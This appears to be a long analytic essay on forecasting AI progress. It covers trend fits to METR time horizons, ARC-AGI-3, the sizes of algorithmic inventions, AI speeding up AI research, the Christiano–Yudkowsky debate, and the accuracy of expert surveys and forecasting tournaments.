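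The S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons, which gives less weight to errors on the longest ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR had rejected S-curves because, with data from only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

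Later models provide a better test, and they show that this version of the S-curve was wrong. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing close to it must have a ceiling below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is too far above four and a half hours for that change to explain the difference.

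Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for the gains from training it to reason step by step. They proved that a product of several S-curves, each starting later than the one before, can keep growing roughly exponentially until the final curve flattens. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

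METR's November update found no sign of levelling off. This also counts against the second model, though less decisively, because the two forecasts had diverged only a few months earlier and the newest time horizons are the least certain. The general idea could still be right even if this fit is wrong. If a new technique started a third S-curve in 2026, the product would keep growing, and Ge and colleagues say their forecast assumes no such breakthrough.

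### ARC-AGI-3 and trends with one point

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The same model scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

In log-odds, the rise from 1% to 70.3% is about 5.5. The true rise was larger because the models started below 1%, but its size can't be calculated without the exact starting score. From 0.1%, for example, it would be 7.8. The log-odds of the 100% score are infinite, but if that score is treated as 99%, changing the setup adds 3.7, two-thirds as much as eight months of progress on the standard setup.

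A rise of 5.5 in log-odds is very large, but it may still have been steady. Had the log-odds risen by the same amount every month from 1% in March, the score would have been about 4% in May, 13% in July and 38% in September. Someone who checked the score only in March and November would see a jump even if the rise had been steady.

The rise also doesn't show how much more capable the models became. In Epoch's formula, a rise in log-odds is the test's steepness, α, multiplied by the gain in capability. At 0.689 units a year, models gain about 0.46 units in eight months, so an α of about 12 would explain the whole rise without acceleration. If progress were twice as fast, an α of 6 would be enough. A lower α would imply a jump in capability, or at least in the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests. With only one earlier score, a forecaster can't tell whether the rise came from a steep test or a jump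 in capability.

ARC-AGI-3 is an even harder case than AlexNet, which had two earlier years of results. ARC-AGI-3 has only a starting score, with no earlier rate of progress, so a jump measured in years of earlier progress is undefined. People who build new tests also tend to choose tasks that current models fail, so a very low first score is partly a result of the design. Ho and colleagues note that most AI tests become too easy within years or even months of their introduction. A fast rise from near zero is therefore fairly ordinary for a new test, although 70% in eight months is surely towards the fast end.

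Later scores would normally help, but ARC-AGI-3 can't provide many because a model that scores 100% has no room to improve.

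## What would make AI capability jump or rise smoothly

The main measures of AI capability show no large jump so far, but they cover only a few years. A jump could still happen if a few inventions matter far more than all the others, if AI speeds up the research that improves it, or if companies make progress that outsiders don't see until a model comes out. Other features of AI development tend to make progress smoother.

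### Inventions of very unequal size

Current language models are based on the Transformer, a 2017 neural network design that largely replaced the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much this switch contributed to progress between 2012 and 2023, compared with other improvements in how researchers train language models.

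One study measured an innovation by how much it reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. The researchers took small models, removed one component at a time and checked how much more computation the model then needed. Most innovations had improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. The gains also overlapped, so the total improvement was 7.9 times, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying them together.

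The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. By extrapolation, it was about 77 times as efficient at the computing budgets of 2017. At the budgets of 2023, the estimated gains were:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
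| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |

These estimates come from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in how fast the advantage grows would change them a lot. The total, about 3,360 times, is also well below an earlier estimate of 22,000 times. If many small innovations explain the whole gap between the two estimates, the Transformer's share falls to 59%, still more than half.

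Even so, the Transformer would not count as a large jump on AI Impacts' scale. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, grew about 4.1 times a year for notable models. On these estimates, algorithmic improvements other than the Transformer added about 1.23 times a year. If everyone had switched at once in 2017, the jump would have been

$$\frac{\ln 77}{\ln(4.1 \times 1.23)} \approx 2.7 \text{ years}$$

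Training models to reason step by step before answering was another major invention. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, or 1.4 years on the same calculation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. If so, this invention mattered more because it sped up later progress than because it caused a jump.

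An invention whose advantage grows with scale can also look like years of steady progress. Some Transformers use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as budgets rise, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about two times. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend against LSTMs could therefore be extrapolating the effect of one old invention, the Transformer, and a growing budget. The forecast would be badly wrong if the budget stopped growing.

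### AI speeding up AI research

Better AI could make AI research faster, which would produce better AI sooner. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use a standard growth model to describe this feedback:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A raised to the power λ − β. Growth slows if λ is smaller than β. If λ is larger, each improvement speeds up the next, and the curve is a hyperbola like the one for warships.

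The best data come from computer chess, where one estimate of λ/β is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimate for several other kinds of software is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. So the evidence is compatible with either outcome. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which makes it too optimistic, but it also holds the stock of computers fixed, which makes it too pessimistic.

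*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a reason why a leap in algorithms might not produce a leap in capability. Researchers usually model capability C as algorithmic quality A times training compute T. If better algorithms pay off only at large scale, an extreme alternative is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose A and T are both 100, so that C is 10,000. If automated researchers raise A to 1,000, the usual model predicts an immediate tenfold gain, while the alternative predicts no gain until T grows. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because their own budgets were growing. If so, automated researchers with a fixed budget might find other kinds of algorithms.

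There is now some direct evidence of feedback. METR had staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its headline estimate was that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

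When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

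If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. Capability also depends on training compute, which has not accelerated. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
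2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so labour must rise by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher rate, the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well, but people are poor judges of their own speed-up. For Claude Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model, staff estimates averaged four times, while Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports an outside estimate of about 1.6 times.

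The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group interprets METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months before the update, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

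The group now expects AI in 2027 that a company would choose over its entire human research staff, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The forecast doesn't depend on progress accelerating further, since extending the recent rate in a straight line gives a date by the end of 2027.

How surprising METR's result is depends heavily on which estimate you use. If you start from 1.4 instead of 1.9 and again attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI, the speed-up is about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, so this would be at the top of his range. METR had better reasons for its headline figure than it could publish, but outsiders can't be sure how large the forecasting error was.

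### Progress that outsiders see only at release

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A constant delay moves the whole trend later without changing its shape, so it doesn't create jumps on AI Impacts' measure. But a shortened delay can. If a company normally releases models nine months after building them and then releases one after three, outsiders see a jump of six months, even though progress inside the company was steady. A lengthening delay can hide an acceleration.

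Anthropic's models show how hard it can be to tell a jump from a change in trend. Mowshowitz writes that, from the public models alone, you could argue that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Including the unreleased models makes that hard to maintain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders would therefore have seen a jump while insiders saw the trend change, and these two readings imply very different forecasts for the following year.

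Written disclosures can also be late or incomplete. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic still thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

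Todd also suggests that Anthropic may have trained Claude Mythos with an unusually large amount of compute, which could explain the apparent jump in capability. If so, progress was abrupt over time but normal for the amount of compute used.

### DeepMind's argument for approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, relies on the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. It makes no such assumption about calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' worth of work in one year, capabilities could shoot up within that year without contradicting the assumption, because research effort would have shot up too.

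They support it with four claims:

1. Large jumps are rare when many people are trying to improve something. AI developers spend billions of dollars a year and employ thousands of researchers, who divide the work into many subproblems. If the subproblems are complements, meaning that a system needs all of them solved, the unsolved ones hold back overall progress. If they are substitutes, total progress is a sum of many partly independent contributions, so it varies less than any one of them. Researchers also try the easiest ideas first, which leaves fewer big gains to find. The historical evidence for this claim is the AI Impacts base rate.
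2. Broad measures of capability have not jumped. One team predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. Another predicted scores on broad tests through a tenfold increase in compute, but with errors of up to 20 points.
3. Jumps on single tasks do occur, but rarely take a model from chance to above 90%. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few examples, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. The two they describe each coincided with an increase in training compute of about ten times or more.
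4. Specific reasons to expect future jumps are weak. They take most seriously the idea of a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many new abilities possible at once. But other technologies have thresholds too, and have rarely jumped.

The plan can work despite some surprises if they aren't too large, too frequent or too general. A sudden improvement in one skill is less dangerous if the system lacks other skills it would need to do harm.

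When a task needs complementary skills, bottlenecks make most advances less important and a few much more important. Suppose a task requires planning, coding and checking, and a system succeeds at planning and coding 90% of the time each but at checking only 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes 8% of tasks. Improving its planning to 99% raises that only to 9%, but improving its checking to 90% raises it to 73%. A system with one remaining weakness may therefore be close to a jump.

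The averaging argument also assumes that no single contribution is enormous. With 100 independent contributions of similar size, the relative spread of the total is a tenth of the spread of each. This doesn't hold when contribution sizes follow a power law with α of 2 or less, because one contribution can dominate the sum. The Transformer's estimated 72% share is a reason to be cautious about the assumption. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that another invention of this kind could be a discontinuous improvement, though they consider it unlikely, and they say that moving to an entirely different approach would require a new plan.

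Growth in compute gives better grounds for expecting smooth progress. The compute used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold each year between 2010 and 2024. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this steady growth may also explain much of why algorithmic progress appears steady. If so, compute growth and algorithmic progress both depend on continued spending, and a shortage of chips or electricity could slow both.

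Measuring progress against inputs makes sense for safety testing, since a developer knows how much compute and effort went into its next model. It is less useful for predicting dates, because a forecaster would first have to predict how fast research effort will grow, and AI feedback makes that the most uncertain input.

### The debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, debated in 2021 whether progress would be gradual or abrupt. Christiano expected continuous progress in fields where many people compete, with heavy investment and rapid economic growth before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought a single insight could matter a great deal and that AI could improve itself in ways that compound. He thought a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ended was more likely under Christiano's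 view than under his own.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about past cases. In a discussion that included Cotra, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human Go players. He asked whether the same kind of neural network would even make a noticeable difference on a graph of chess programs' strength over time. Go had attracted less effort than chess, so a large gain in Go might be weak evidence about fields where many people are already working.

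Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a prediction that would test their views, but settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of a gold medal.

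Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* recounts that Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems in 2024, which was enough for a silver medal. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano conceded. Both systems solved five problems but not the sixth, so his forecast about the hardest problem was correct.

Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted them equally might therefore favour Yudkowsky two to one after the gold medal. Without a gold medal, the shift towards Christiano would have been only 92/84, or about 1.1 to one. Christiano later agreed with a commenter that even the two-to-one update would be unreasonable as a general rule, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully.

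He had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he said it would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving. It also wouldn't test trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

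*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, a forum comment, argues that the trend in AI time horizons could have predicted a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It starts from a 20-minute time horizon for OpenAI's o3 at an 80% success rate and allows nine months of further progress, including six for the delay between building a model and releasing it. If the horizon doubles every three months, it reaches 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem.

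A reply fairly warned about adjusting the calculation after the fact. With METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the result is only 49 minutes. The gold medal came sooner than either man had thought likely, but a silver one year and a gold the next is not clear evidence of a jump, because progress can be much faster than expected and still be gradual.

### The distribution of step sizes

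The gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimated are the closest thing to a measured distribution of step sizes in AI. The distribution is highly skewed, with one very large innovation, a handful that improved efficiency about twofold and many that did less. But there are too few innovations to tell a power law from a lognormal, and the largest gains are extrapolations. The data also describe inventions, which researchers adopt over time, rather than the steps between successive leading models.

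Progress looks smoother in older evidence. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes Grace's 2013 review of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Improvements in these areas were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over periods of years. Sherry and Thompson found larger, rarer steps partly because their method left out most small gains.

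A more direct test would compare each new record on Epoch's index or METR's time horizon with the previous trend, then fit a curve to the largest steps. Measurement errors would make this difficult. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is wide enough to create or hide a large step by itself. There are also few records. If one step in 100 were enormous, a series of 40 steps would have a 67% chance of containing none.

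## How surveys of AI researchers have fared

Forecasters with too few past advances to fit a curve often ask AI researchers for their predictions. The longest-running source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Its respondents predicted dates that were far too late for mathematics and probably too late for programming. But the dates depend so heavily on how AI Impacts worded the questions and averaged the answers that it is sometimes hard to tell what the researchers believed.

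### Who answered, and what they were asked

For its surveys, AI Impacts contacts everyone it can reach who published at certain leading AI venues in the previous year. It drew on two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and on six venues in later rounds. The four rounds had 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 authors, offered $50 to one trial group of 1,003 and nothing to another, and then decided to pay everyone. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 15% answered at least one question.

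The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence, which means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked about the automation of all jobs, which means that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

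Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in a number of years for each. The other half receive three numbers of years from now, such as 10, 20 and 40, and fill in a probability for each.

### Where the tail of the published curve comes from

Suppose a researcher gives high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to those three points. The gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of the points but usually not all three. AI Impacts then averages all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The published date is the year when that average reaches 50%.

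In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) redid this calculation with different choices at each step. Some of the gamma curves fit badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000. But switching to curves that pass through all three points hardly changed the pooled result.

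The rule for pooling forecasts matters much more. If seven of ten researchers are certain that all jobs will be automated by 2150, and the other three think it practically impossible before the year 3000, then for every year in between, the mean of their probabilities is 70% and the median is 100%. The mean can't reach 80% until the three sceptics' average probability reaches one third.

Something similar happened with the real answers:

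| Question | Pooling rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All jobs | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The first two rows use AI Impacts' method and the third is Adamczewski's preferred version. For all jobs, the published 50% date is 2116, slightly later than in this reanalysis.)

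The 2843 date comes from averaging people who disagree enormously. The individual curves are gamma distributions, whose tails are too thin to produce it. One large group of respondents thought the automation of all jobs was nearly certain by 2080, and another gave it almost no chance by then. The long tail mostly reflects the spread of opinion in the field, and few researchers held views that looked like the published curve.

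Averaging the years themselves would not give a useful forecast. Among respondents who gave a number of years for a 50% chance of automating all jobs, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000, evidently because a few people entered extremely large numbers.

Adamczewski prefers the median of the probabilities but has very little confidence that it is better than the mean. The mean seems preferable for someone worried about early surprises. Most respondents gave the automation of all jobs by 2040 a very low probability, while a minority gave it a high one, and the minority's answers barely affect the median.

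### How wording moves the dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers in two ways when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Some were given probabilities and asked for years, and their median answer was a 50% chance within 20 years. Others were given years and asked for probabilities, and their median answers were 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Pooling the answers to each version gave a 50% chance within 17 years for the first and 34 years for the second. Researchers were assigned a version at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

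The effect also appears in narrower questions. The median respondent among those asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance that AI could fully automate the work of a retail salesperson by 2043. Among those asked for years, about 85% gave an earlier date for the same 50% chance. AI Impacts combines the two versions with equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

The difference between tasks and jobs is larger still. The pooled 50% dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all jobs, although a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several possible reasons. When asked about jobs rather than tasks, people may think of physical work or picture companies actually replacing their staff. Only the task question told respondents to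 assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about all jobs had also just considered particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either question. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for jobs.

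Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If an area had covered 20% of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far below the 93 years for jobs. This projection assumed no acceleration, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

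### How the date has moved

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts later used different wording and surveyed different people, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of automating all jobs |
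|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Surveyed researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that interval. Adding four publication venues to the 2023 survey doesn't explain the shift, because researchers from those venues held similar opinions to the rest.

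The thirteen-year shift in the date for a 50% chance, from 2060 to 2047, reflects a modest change in probability because the pooled 2023 curve is fairly flat in that region. It takes 63 years to climb from 50% to 80%. A straight line between those two points would pass 56% in 2060, and the real curve probably lies a little above it. The 2023 respondents therefore gave high-level machine intelligence perhaps a 60% chance of arriving by 2060, up from 50% in the 2022 survey. The date for a 10% chance moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

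Forecasts for particular tasks also moved less. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year.

People still usually quote the date 2047. AI Impacts describes the December 2024 survey results as "sooner than we thought", but that wasn't true of every answer. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, a few years later than the date given in 2023.

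In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast, within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. Both medians were the same as in 2016.

### Scoring the task forecasts

The surveys also covered 39 narrower tasks, for which forecasts are easier to compare with events. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. A demonstration therefore shows that a task is feasible, but a task that no one has demonstrated may also be feasible, because perhaps no lab has tried it.

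| Task | 50% chance by (2023 survey) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a description and examples | 2025 | Early |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2028 or sooner | Probably early |
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | 2028 or sooner | Probably early |
| Write a song that passes for a famous artist's | 2028 or sooner | Hard to judge without a listening test |
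| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 2035 | Depends on the paper |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 | Depends on the standard and the amount of human help |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Early |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Early |

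In 2022, respondents expected AI to be able to do the Python task in about 2027. A year later they said 2025, although the models of 2023 could arguably already do it. The two "probably early" entries are based on METR's time horizons. A model that completes about half of week-long software tasks should be able to build a payment site or fine-tune another model, at least if a leading lab works on it for a year.

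The survey's forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem by September 2026 and hundreds of other open problems by October, around two decades earlier than respondents had predicted.

This list may make the researchers' errors look more one-sided than they were. A milestone that arrives early counts as an error immediately, but a late one can't be counted until its forecast date has passed. Many of the dates given in 2023 fall after 2026, so it is too soon to tell which of those milestones will be late. Some physical tasks could easily be.

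The 2016 survey's forecasts can be checked over a longer period. Its respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by the early 2020s, but in 2023 researchers still expected this to happen in the future. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. The forecast dates for automating the work of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople were also later than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier.

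Part of that drift is an artefact of the survey design. AI Impacts kept asking about every task, even those AI could arguably already do, and the format only allows future dates. A respondent who thought AI had mastered a task years ago could not say so, and the earliest date they could give moved later with each new survey.

### Earlier predictions that were too optimistic

Experts in earlier decades made the opposite error, expecting advances much too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. No program beat Kasparov in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence.

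Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University has said that polls of AI experts have a poor record. In support, Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites a 2012 study that found experts' long-range predictions were no more accurate than non-experts'.

A forecaster who knew only this history in 2023 might well have moved the survey's dates later, which would have made the mathematics forecasts even worse. The direction of past errors was a poor guide here because the founders of the field extrapolated from a handful of small programs, whereas the respondents of 2023 had seen a decade of rapid progress.

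### What a missed median proves

If a survey's medians are well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive before their median dates. If the errors were independent, the chance of all eight milestones arriving early would be 1 in 256, and we could reject the medians with some confidence.

But the errors are correlated. Proving publishable theorems and solving famous open problems are nearly the same achievement, and both rely on the same language models that write Python and build websites. The survey also closed in October 2023, six months before progress appears to have roughly doubled in speed, based on Epoch's index. A single change like this would make many of the forecasts too late at once. The early milestones in the table are therefore closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to five.

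A median also leaves out how unsure the respondents were. Suppose the pooled forecast for a long-standing mathematical problem were an exponential curve, the simplest kind of gamma distribution, with its median at 27 years. The chance of a solution within the first three years would be

$$1 - 2^{-3/27} \approx 7\%$$

This is a surprise, but no more of one than many forecasters meet every year. A rival who had put the median at five years would have given 34%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the rival by between four and five to one, which is a substantial update but a long way from proof. (The real pooled curve needn't be exponential, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the effect.)

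The same goes for the headline forecast. The pooled curve gives a 20% chance that high-level machine intelligence will arrive by 2031, and outcomes that a good forecaster rates at 20% should happen one time in five. Arrival in 2031 would therefore not by itself prove the forecast wrong, although newspapers would surely report that experts had been wrong by 16 years.

Pooling can make this defence too easy, however. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that all but a few combinations of a date and a probability were more or less endorsed by someone. When opinions are that spread out, the pooled curve will cover almost any outcome, even if most of the individual forecasts were bad. For the automation of all tasks or jobs by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. The two groups can't both have been well informed. Scoring each respondent separately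 would reveal more than scoring the pool, though each person answered questions about only four of the tasks.

### Who takes part

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected instead that researchers who don't worry about AI may have ignored the invitation. Both concerns are reasonable, because 85% of those invited to take Grace's survey didn't answer.

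AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that a 15% response rate is respectable for such a large mailing. A comparable survey of AI researchers got 4%. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few respondents quit when they saw questions about human extinction. This doesn't rule out bias from the absence of people who never opened the email. An informal poll, which AI Impacts calls tiny, suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions.

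The differences in response rates that AI Impacts could measure were fairly small. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and women were 66% as likely. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. Even if they made up half of everyone invited, they would be 42% of respondents instead of 50%, and correcting for this would make the pooled date less than a year earlier (0.08 × 11), whereas rewording the question moves it by 17 years.

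### Whether AI researchers can forecast

Knowing how to build AI is a different skill from estimating when it will pass some milestone, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They add that researchers may know little about the non-technical influences on progress. The researchers they surveyed gave different answers depending on whether they were asked for a year or a probability, which is some evidence that they lacked forecasting skill, since people with settled views about a date should answer both questions similarly. Many of them had probably never thought about the dates before the survey.

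When asked which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named one in computing or mathematics (91 answers). No one can score these forecasts yet, because the last jobs have not been automated. The answers do suggest that working closely on a subject can make its difficulties seem large.

AI Impacts defends the surveys on more modest grounds, arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future of AI, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. It advises readers to treat the dates as rough estimates and to do more careful work before acting on the exact numbers.

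Changes in the forecast dates between surveys are probably more informative than the dates themselves. AI Impacts asks nearly identical questions each time and pools the answers in the same way, so much of the error from wording and averaging should cancel. The 2023 survey is good evidence that the previous year's progress was faster than many researchers had expected, but weak evidence that high-level machine intelligence will arrive around 2047.

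## How forecasting tournaments and panels have fared

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gained nothing by being accurate, and few had any record as forecasters. Tournaments and panels can offer prizes for accuracy and recruit people with good forecasting records. Their participants have still tended to underestimate AI progress, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes by several years.

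### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had incentives to argue persuasively as well as forecast accurately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

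Four of those answers came from tests of AI ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
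| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
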